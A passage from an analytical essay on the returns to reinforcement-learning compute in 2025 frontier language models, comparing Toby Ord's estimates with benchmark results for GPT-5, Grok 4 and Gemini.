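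Ord presented this as an educated guess, and it is much weaker than the comparison between RL and thinking. It combines exchange rates from very different systems, and a small error in either one changes the answer enormously. In exponents, the calculation is

$$100^{1.5 \times 2} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

where 1.5 converts pretraining into inference and 2 converts inference into RL. If pretraining and inference compute were worth the same, the 1.5 would become 1 and the answer would fall to 10,000. If the 2 were also 1.5, it would fall to 1,000. The longest of OpenAI's charts covers a 10,000-fold increase, so the million-fold figure also assumes that the trend continues for another two orders of magnitude.

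### What each tenfold step costs

In Ord's view, scaling up RL had still been worthwhile because it started from so little compute. Suppose pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 1% of that, for a total of 1.01. Raising RL tenfold brings the total to 1.10, an increase of 9%. The same tenfold increase adds far more compute once RL is as large as pretraining.

| RL as a share of pretraining | Total training compute | Total multiplied by | Extra compute |
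|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.10 to 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 | 90 |

If OpenAI's charts are a guide, each row brings about the same benefit, doubling the odds of a correct answer on AIME. Each row also uses ten times as much extra compute as the one before. At first nobody notices the increase, because pretraining makes up most of the total cost.

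Ord's estimate also gives a rough idea of when a developer should stop increasing RL. If ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, it cuts the cost of running the model by two-thirds. Raising RL spending from 10% to 100% of the cost of pretraining then pays for itself if the developer would otherwise spend at least 1.4 times the cost of pretraining on running the model. For an increase from 100% to 1,000%, the threshold is 13.5 times. Ord notes that leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so the first increase looks easy to justify, but the second would require a very heavily used model.

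Ord estimated that by late 2025, RL compute had grown about a million-fold since the first efforts, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another million-fold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about half a million. xAI's launch chart suggested that RL compute had already caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4. Ord compared the scale-up from there to replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size.

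He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In the October essay he expected that another tenfold increase would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase. The later wording leaves room for ten times as much growth, which matters when scoring the forecast.

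Josh You had predicted a slowdown at about the same point, but only because RL compute would have to grow more slowly once it reached the scale of the largest training runs. Ord added that each further increase would also bring little improvement for its cost. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, also predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

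### Objections and replies

One commenter on LessWrong, where Ord's essay appeared as *How well does RL scale?*, argued that the exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of RL. In the commenter's view, longer thinking helps a given model only up to a ceiling, which RL raises, and nobody would use RL to reach a score that an existing model can already reach by thinking for longer. As an example, the commenter said that Grok 4 had probably received at least 10,000 times as much RL as an early version of itself. By Ord's rule, the early version should match Grok 4 if allowed to think 100 times as long, but the commenter doubted that it would.

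In reply, Ord agreed about the ceiling. He thought most of RL's benefit came from letting a model make good use of much longer chains of thought. But users get that benefit only if someone pays for the longer chains, so RL does not prevent the cost per answer from rising.

The commenter found this much less controversial than the essay. The commenter argued that if RL keeps making longer thinking useful, progress can continue, and people will pay more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. The commenter expected the next three tenfold increases in RL to bring at least as much as the last three. Ord doubted that most customers would pay so much more. Many subscribers pay about $1 a day, and a 1,000-fold increase in thinking would raise that to $1,000. He put the limit for most people at about $10 a day in the near future, though he thought some industrial uses, such as coding,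 might support far higher prices. He also expected progress to slow, but said his main claim was only that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* takes a position between them. It agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks that a model can already solve some of the time. But RL also lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, so no exchange rate applies to those tasks. AIME scores provide little evidence about them, since even the earliest o1 on OpenAI's chart solved a quarter of the problems.

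Epoch AI also notes that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is expensive today may soon be cheap. It adds that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, the old charts understate the gain from a given amount of RL compute now.

Another objection on LessWrong concerned Ord's explanation of the shallow slope. He had linked it to how little information a model gets from each RL attempt. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

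A commenter pointed out that a fixed disadvantage of this kind cannot change a slope. Suppose that a score rises by $b$ points with each tenfold increase in compute $C$, and that RL needs $k$ times as much compute as pretraining for the same effect. Then

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10}(C/k) = (a - b\log_{10}k) + b\log_{10}C$$

The whole line moves down, but it still rises by $b$ for each tenfold increase. The line would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord accepted this point, which doesn't change his measured slopes but removes one reason to think they reflect a basic limit of RL.

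A better explanation then came up in the exchange. Answers get longer during training, so later steps take more compute. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps $N$, total compute rises with $N^2$, and 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises them half as much as it would if answers stayed the same length.

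Ord offered this calculation tentatively because it rests on some large assumptions. One difficulty is that longer answers also raise scores directly, which should make the line steeper. The commenter agreed with the arithmetic and noted that developers could improve the slope by limiting answer length, but had little reason to while good problems were scarcer than compute. The commenter also expected better returns once companies put as much effort into training data as into chips.

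The commenter guessed that, with those changes, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, rather than the million times Ord estimated. That is still inefficient, but a developer could reach it with three or four more tenfold increases in RL. Experiments with published compute can test such claims much better than OpenAI's unlabelled charts.

### GPT-5's results

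OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports 94.6% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 74.9% on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 pro, a version that thinks for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond. An early version of o3 had already scored 87.7% in December 2024, so the record on that test rose by the equivalent of only one or two questions in eight months.

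GPT-5 improved more on o3 in other tests. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, it scored 46.2% against o3's 31.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet for complex programming*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 88% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, with a third fewer errors than o3. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also found that, in ordinary use, GPT-5 gave about 80% fewer replies containing a factual error than o3 did.

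The medical result is some evidence that progress extended beyond mathematics and code. It does not show that training on mathematics and code carried over to medicine, because OpenAI built HealthBench and worked specifically on health questions for GPT-5.

OpenAI found that GPT-5 outperformed o3 on visual reasoning, programming and graduate-level science while using 50–80% fewer output tokens. The reduction was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 used 22% fewer tokens and made 45% fewer tool calls with both models at high effort. These results complicate the view that gains come from ever longer answers.

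METR, an organization outside OpenAI, measures models' time horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks, so o1, o3 and GPT-5 can be compared on the same version of the test.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |

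The horizon grew 3.2-fold from o1 to o3 and 1.8-fold from o3 to GPT-5, with about four months between releases each time. It therefore doubled about every two and a half months in the first period and every four and a half in the second. METR's older test suite shows the same pattern, with increases of 2.3-fold and 1.5-fold. GPT-5 arrived on the schedule OpenAI's researchers had predicted after o3, but its gain on this measure was smaller than o3's.

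The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap a good deal, but GPT-5's lead is more certain than the overlap suggests, because the intervals mostly reflect how much the results might change with a different set of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. METR published both figures before the correction of March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method tended to overstate the horizons of strong models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

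A model's success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length, which its time horizon doesn't show. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much RL compute did GPT-5 use?

Ord noticed that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Under his rule, a threefold reduction in tokens corresponds to ten times as much RL, and he wrote that the difference "would fit the expected pattern" if GPT-5 had received a further tenfold increase in RL.

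OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the tenfold estimate comes from the rule and cannot be evidence for it. The estimate also depends heavily on which result one starts from. OpenAI's range of 50–80% fewer tokens than o3 is a two- to fivefold reduction. Squaring those factors gives 4 to 25 times as much RL compute.

The AIME trend is even less help, partly because the exam has only 30 problems. If each tenfold increase in RL adds 0.76 to the log-odds, the rise from o3's 88% to GPT-5's 94.6% would take about 14 times as much RL. That estimate would fall to about three times if GPT-5 had gotten one fewer problem right, and rise to nearly 300 times if it had gotten one more right. The two scores may also come from different versions of the exam.

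METR's figures suggest a smaller increase in RL. If ten times as much RL lengthened the time horizon 3.2-fold between o1 and o3, the 1.8-fold growth from o3 to GPT-5 would correspond to about three times as much RL. This calculation is shaky too, because OpenAI taught o3 to use tools, which probably helped it on METR's tasks regardless of compute.

These estimates all assume that RL compute explains the whole difference between the models. OpenAI could also have improved GPT-5's base model, the problems it was trained on or its algorithms, and any of these improvements would lower the amount of RL compute needed to explain the scores.

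GPT-5's total training compute sets a loose upper limit on how much its RL could have grown from o3's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI had released earlier in 2025 using about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had guessed that o3's RL stage already took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. If that was right, a further tenfold increase would have brought GPT-5's RL alone to roughly the size of GPT-4.5's entire training, which is inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate. If o3's RL was much smaller, as Ord supposed, a tenfold increase would easily have fit within that estimate. Chip time does not convert neatly into FLOP, so this comparison cannot settle the question, but it shows that Ord's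 figure and Greenblatt's are hard to reconcile.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed many people

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, because each earlier numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, and some news outlets declared that scaling was dead.

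*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the release as closer to a product launch, with several models and a router, than to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that its writer had expected. Some people moved their forecasts for advanced AI to later dates. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes complaints about cost, performance and the interface for developers, and notes that GPT-5 trailed rival models on some independent tests of abstract reasoning. *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that GPT-5's programming score was about ten points below the *AI 2027* scenario's projection for that month.

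The post on the Effective Altruism Forum also said that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4, but denied that progress had stalled. METR's results contradict the first claim. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 60 times as long. But o1 and o3 had come out in between, so users who already had o3 saw only the last 1.8-fold increase when GPT-5 launched. No reasoning models had come out between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make the improvement seem smaller.

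GPT-5's smaller training run also doesn't show that more compute had stopped helping. Josh You told Transformer he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then focused on scaling up post-training, which includes RL. Its computing budget for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted. Epoch AI expected final training runs to grow again once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. If that account is right, GPT-5's RL was limited in 2025 more by a lack of know-how than by a lack of chips.

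## Grok 4: ten times the reinforcement learning compute

A month before GPT-5 came out, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and said it had used about ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, its model of February 2025. OpenAI never disclosed a comparable figure for GPT-5. Comparing Grok 3 and Grok 4 gives an imperfect measure of what another tenfold increase achieved, because xAI also changed the training data, the algorithms and the use of tools.

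### What xAI disclosed

On 9 July 2025, xAI opened its Grok 4 launch livestream with a slide comparing the training compute of its models. The slide showed that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the same amount of compute for pretraining. It also showed that Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as Grok 3, and as much for RL as for pretraining. These figures imply that Grok 3's RL compute was about a tenth of its pretraining compute.

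The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 graphics chips. It reports "smooth performance gains" during a run with more than ten times the compute "used previously". It also reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient, and that xAI collected checkable problems from many more fields, having previously relied mainly on mathematics and code. xAI also trained Grok 4 to use a code interpreter and web search, while Grok 3 had to work out how to use such tools without specific practice.

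xAI's staff gave the tenfold figure in several versions. The Information reported it as a comparison with Grok 3. On the livestream, co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Grok 4 had received ten times as much RL compute as any rival model, according to R&D World. Outsiders cannot check this. Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, which made "100 times more training than Grok 2".

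Musk's hundredfold figure does not match the slide, which implies that total training compute grew only about 1.8-fold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. His figure comes from multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a later tenfold increase in RL, which started from a much smaller base.

### GPU-time and FLOP

The slide is weak evidence even for the tenfold increase. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted in *xAI's Grok 4* (2025) that the slide's vertical axis had no labels and warned against treating it as precise.

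xAI also did not specify whether it was comparing FLOP or GPU-time, the hours for which its chips were in use, and the two differ a lot for RL. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL the model has to write its own attempts one token after another. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory and then does relatively little arithmetic with them. Developers generate many answers side by side to reduce the waste, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for data.

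The share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves is its utilisation, $u$. For RL and pretraining on the same type of chip,

$$\frac{\text{RL FLOP}}{\text{pretraining FLOP}} = \frac{\text{RL GPU-time}}{\text{pretraining GPU-time}} \times \frac{u_{\text{RL}}}{u_{\text{pretraining}}}$$

When Epoch AI estimates other developers' training costs, it assumes a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. If both took equal GPU-time, RL would use half as many FLOP as pretraining at the midpoints of these ranges, and between a seventh and four-thirds as many at the extremes.

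Grok 4's prices offer another rough check. xAI charged $3 per million tokens the model read and $15 per million it wrote, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. If the difference reflects chip time, writing a token takes about five times as long as reading one, so RL would use about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining in the same GPU-time. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, so the ratio may be misleading.

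Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training used $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A fifth to a half of that would put Grok 4's RL at roughly $0.9$ to $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's overview estimates Grok 4's whole training at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, only about $0.4 \times 10^{26}$ more than Grok 3's, which leaves less room for RL than even the lower value. But this difference means little because both totals are so uncertain. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague" and warns of significant uncertainty in its own figures.

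In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI predicted that RL could match the largest training runs within about a year. xAI may have reached that point only two months later if compute is measured in GPU-time, and Toby Ord took the slide as a sign that it had. But You's prediction was in FLOP, and by that measure Grok 4's RL was probably still two to five times smaller than its pretraining.

Dario Amodei had predicted that spending on RL would rise to hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. If half of that time went to RL, xAI spent about $245 million on it. This supports Amodei's forecast only to the extent that the slide is reliable, because Epoch AI's estimate relies on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up training from Grok 3.

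### Results against Grok 3 and rival models

xAI released two versions. Grok 4 is a single model that works through a problem once. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies on the same problem at once, and the copies then compare their work. Musk said on the livestream that Heavy used roughly ten times as much inference compute, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). He added that the copies do not simply vote, since often only one of them finds the solution. Heavy's scores therefore show what extra inference compute adds and should not count towards the gain from RL.

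Grok 3's results come from xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 when the most common of 64 answers was used. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives 77.3% without that method. For Grok 4, The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* reports the results on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* reports the results with tools, Grok 4 Heavy's AIME score and both GPQA scores.

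| Test | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Heavy | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | – | 25.4% | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, o3 21% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 38.6% | 44.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.9%, o3 24.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 77.3% (93.3% with 64 answers) | – | 100% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.6% | 87.5% | 88.9% | early o3 87.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | 15.9% | – | Claude Opus 4 8.6% |
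| METR 50% time horizon, older task suite | – | 110 minutes | – | o3 92 minutes |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points without tools and by 12 points with them. Tools added 13 points to Grok 4's score but only about 5 to Gemini's and 4 to o3's. Much of Grok 4's lead therefore came from using tools well, which xAI had trained it to do during the RL stage. That stage included a new kind of training as well as more training.

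xAI's staff also said on the livestream that the score without tools had climbed from single digits to about a quarter as training compute increased. This is rare evidence of how RL affects a test that covers far more than mathematics and code. It does not give a return per order of magnitude, because they gave neither the exact starting score nor the increase in compute. From a start of 3%, the odds of a correct answer would have risen 11-fold, and from 9% only 3.4-fold. Nor does it show that skills carried over from mathematics to other subjects, since xAI had added training problems from many other fields.

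Heavy scored 50.7% on the exam's text-only questions, and xAI based its claim that Heavy was the first model to reach 50% on that score. On the full exam, which includes images, Heavy scored 44.4% and the single model scored 38.6%, so about ten times as much inference compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a tenfold increase in thinking had quadrupled the odds on AIME. The tests differ, but running copies in parallel appears to have used a lot of extra compute to gain a few points here.

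Grok 4 led other companies' models most clearly on ARC-AGI-2, where its odds of solving a task were about twice those of Claude Opus 4. A month later, GPT-5 scored lower, at 9.9%, but cost $0.73 per task against $2 to $4 for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten Grok 4's record with 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025).

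The lead on METR's software tasks was smaller. Grok 4's 50% time horizon was 1.2 times as long as o3's, and GPT-5 soon raised the record to 137 minutes, according to figures in tdko's thread on LessWrong. These figures come from METR's older task suite, so they are lower than the horizons METR later calculated for o3 and GPT-5. But at 80% reliability, Grok 4's horizon was only about 15 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 had both reached 20. METR's list of updates has no entry for Grok 3, so the two Grok models can't be compared on this measure.

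Grok 4's results outside exam-style benchmarks were mixed. Lambert considered it a major technical achievement but also "a bit benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to do well on benchmarks. On an early leaderboard where users of the service Yupp rated answers, it ranked around the middle, far lower than expected from its test scores. But it did very well at running a simulated vending-machine business. xAI reports that it finished with an average of $4,694 over five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human participants. This is some evidence of progress on long tasks that do not resemble exam questions.

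### Epoch AI's study of its mathematics

xAI paid Epoch AI to examine Grok 4's mathematics, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combines benchmark scores with a close reading of the model's solutions and the impressions of two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki.

The study first covered 105 short-answer problems from AIME 2025, another contest called HMMT, and two practice versions of AIME. Grok 4 solved 88%, beating the previous record of 85% shared by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The difference is about three problems. Epoch AI attributed the improvement to Grok 4 carrying out long calculations more reliably. For example, Grok 4 was the first model in these tests to solve a problem about random lines through a hexagon. The official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles, but Grok 4 converted the problem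 into coordinates and worked through a quadruple integral.

Epoch AI advised readers to disregard xAI's higher scores with Python on these contests, because the problems are meant to be solved by hand. One AIME problem is to find how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them directly, but without Python, Grok 4 found the answer in 2 of 100 attempts.

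Proofs were harder for Grok 4. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but xAI's own staff had graded the work. Epoch AI read Heavy's best solutions to the two hardest problems and found a serious error in each. One solution used an argument for infinitely many points that works only for finitely many. The other proved that people could share fractions of cupcakes, but the problem required whole ones.

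The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad provided a more independent test. MathArena, the benchmark project run by Balunovic and colleagues, had human judges grade proofs without knowing which model wrote them. It generated 32 answers to each problem and had the model pick the best one. Grok 4 scored 12%, partly because many of its answers gave a result with no argument. With a prompt that xAI had used in training, it scored 21%. It never earned more than 3 of the 7 points for any solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced complete solutions to one problem, and unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI did far better.

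One would expect the gap between short answers and proofs, because a program cannot easily check a proof written in ordinary language. Ten times the RL on checkable problems had helped little with the related skill of writing proofs, at least without better prompting.

Grok 4 did reasonably well on FrontierMath, whose private problems reduce the risk of leaks. It scored 12% and 14% in two runs, behind only o4-mini among the models Epoch AI had tested, and solved six problems that none of the others had. The two mathematicians praised its ability to find obscure papers but thought its proofs were not good enough for research.

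Epoch AI concluded that the extra RL had brought a "clear—but incremental" improvement. It added that raising RL to the scale of the largest training runs had not immediately produced a system that could do a mathematician's job, and that building one would take considerably more scale or different methods.

### What one tenfold increase shows

A steady logarithmic trend also produces modest gains, so incremental progress does not mean that returns on RL had fallen. Detecting a decline would require comparing Grok 4's gain with the gain from an earlier tenfold increase in RL compute.

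Grok's AIME scores can be roughly compared with OpenAI's charts, on which each tenfold increase in RL compute doubled the odds of a correct answer. Grok 3 scored 77.3%, or odds of 3.4 to 1. Grok 4 scored 88% in Epoch AI's study, or odds of 7.3 to 1, and probably did better on AIME alone, because the other contests in the study are somewhat harder. The odds therefore at least doubled, much as they had between o1 and o3.

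On GPQA Diamond, the improvement from 84.6% to 87.5% multiplied the odds by only 1.3 after a correction for guessing. That test was already close to saturation, so a few faulty questions could hide part of the gain. Grok 3's score may also have benefited from 64 answers per question, as its main AIME score did.

Neither figure isolates the effect of RL compute. If the sixfold efficiency gain multiplied the tenfold increase in compute, Grok 4's training had 60 times the effective compute of Grok 3's, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude. A 2.15-fold rise in the odds of a correct answer on AIME would then be about 1.5-fold per order of magnitude. xAI did not specify whether the two gains multiply. Better training problems probably account for part of the remaining improvement.

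The returns look worse if Ba was right that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as any other model, because that advantage did not put it far ahead. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by only 3 points on the short-answer contests. It also scored 73 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, against 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Analytics India Magazine. Rivals may have compensated with better data or methods, or Ba may have underestimated how much RL they used.

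Lambert argued that the slide did not show RL "saturating already", citing the speed of new releases, the rapid rise in benchmark scores and the resources that all the leading companies were putting into RL. He is right about the slide, which compares amounts of compute and does not measure the resulting gains in performance. But his other evidence concerns the pace of progress more than the gains from additional compute. The AIME comparison supports him better because it shows no clear drop in those gains, though it is only one comparison, on the kind of problem where RL works best.

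### Later Grok models

xAI promised in the Grok 4 announcement to continue scaling RL "to unprecedented levels". On the livestream, one of its researchers named a constraint that more chips would not remove: the shortage of hard problems with checkable answers, which You and Ryan Greenblatt had raised two months earlier.

By the time it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, xAI was called SpaceXAI and had bought Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company trained the model alongside Cursor and aimed it at programming and office work. According to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, the training covered hundreds of thousands of tasks and emphasized multi-step software projects. In a 2026 post reproduced by Backlist, Musk wrote that a new 1.5-trillion-parameter base model had received a lot of Cursor's data and would start RL within days. These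 statements suggest that xAI addressed the shortage of problems partly by acquiring a source of realistic programming work. None of them gives an amount of RL compute, so they can't be used to extend the comparison between Grok 3 and Grok 4 to Grok 4.5.

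## Gemini and Claude: fast gains with undisclosed training compute

Google and Anthropic published even less than xAI about the RL compute behind their 2025 models. Google reported that it had increased RL compute for Gemini 2.5 but gave no amount, and Anthropic gave no figures for Claude. Both companies released new models every few months with much higher scores, which are good evidence of how fast the models improved but poor evidence of how much additional RL compute raises scores. Two Claude models are a partial exception because outsiders used them to separate the effects of training from those of longer answers.

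### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched its first reasoning model, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), credited the gains to a "significantly enhanced base model" and better post-training, which includes RL.

According to Google's technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company gave RL more compute, changed the algorithms to keep longer runs stable, and added tasks that require tools and several steps. Some rewards came from programs that checked answers, and others from a model that graded the work. Google also reported a considerable improvement "straight out of pre-training", before any RL.

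Google's comparison leaves out Gemini 2.0 Pro, an experimental model from February 2025. The most recent earlier Pro model in the comparison is therefore Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was about a year older and answered without a long chain of thought.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 17.5% | 88.0% | 29.7% | 72.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.1% | 86.4% | 65.2% | 82.8% |
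| SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | 22.3% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 24.9% | 54.0% | 29.9% | 26.9% |

The last row helps separate the causes. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and a long chain of thought can't supply a fact the model never learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled twice as many facts as 1.5 Pro, which suggests that a better base model contributed to its other gains too. The smaller Flash model recalled slightly fewer facts than its predecessor but gained 42 points on AIME, so most of that gain probably came from reasoning training and longer answers. But Google trains its Flash models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, so some of the improvement may come from a better teacher rather than from RL.

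Ordinary users saw a smaller change than the AIME scores suggest. On LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than 1.5 Pro. Under the usual rating formula, that means people prefer the newer model in about two out of three comparisons between the two.

### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

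Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, compare the result with Google's 28 points a year earlier. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language that lets a program check each step of a proof, and Google's specialised systems then ran for two to three days. In 2025, a version of Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs as they would a student's, but did not examine the model or how Google ran it.

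Google used Deep Think, a mode where Gemini explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. It trained this version with new RL techniques on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, gave it a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions.

OpenAI's model worked without tools, and three former medallists graded each proof until they agreed on a score. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei attributed the result to advances in general-purpose RL and more inference compute (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Noam Brown said that the model was not specific to the Olympiad and that new techniques had made it much better at tasks with hard-to-verify results. Brown shared no technical details (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*).

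The medals are relevant to the doubt that RL could work where a program cannot easily grade the answer. Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had fully solved only one of the six problems. Within days, two companies had shown that language models could write long, correct proofs. Google's medal is evidence that RL can work on a new kind of task, but not that skill at short-answer problems carries over to proofs, because Google had trained the winning model on proofs. OpenAI's claim of a general method would be stronger evidence of transfer if outsiders could check it.

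Much of the improvement may also have come from inference compute. Brown said that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours. Going from 30 seconds to three hours, for example, would be a 360-fold increase. If each tenfold increase in thinking quadrupled the odds of success, as it did for o1 on AIME, a 360-fold increase would multiply them by about 35, enough to raise a score from 13% to 83%. Proofs may not follow that trend, but the calculation shows that a gold medal does not by itself imply a large return on RL.

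Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level at the final of the main university programming contest, according to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025).

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, nearly eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one. The card's only sentence on how Google used RL mentions techniques that use "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". Luong and Lockhart had described the Olympiad model's training in almost the same words, so Google probably used some of those methods in a public product within four months. The card does not give the amount of compute used.

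The scores below come from Google DeepMind. The last column shows how much the odds of a correct answer rose, corrected for guessing on GPQA Diamond.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 88.0% | 95.0% | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 91.9% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.6% | 37.5% | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | 59.6% | 76.2% | 2.2 |
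| ARC-AGI-2 | 4.9% | 31.1% | 8.8 |

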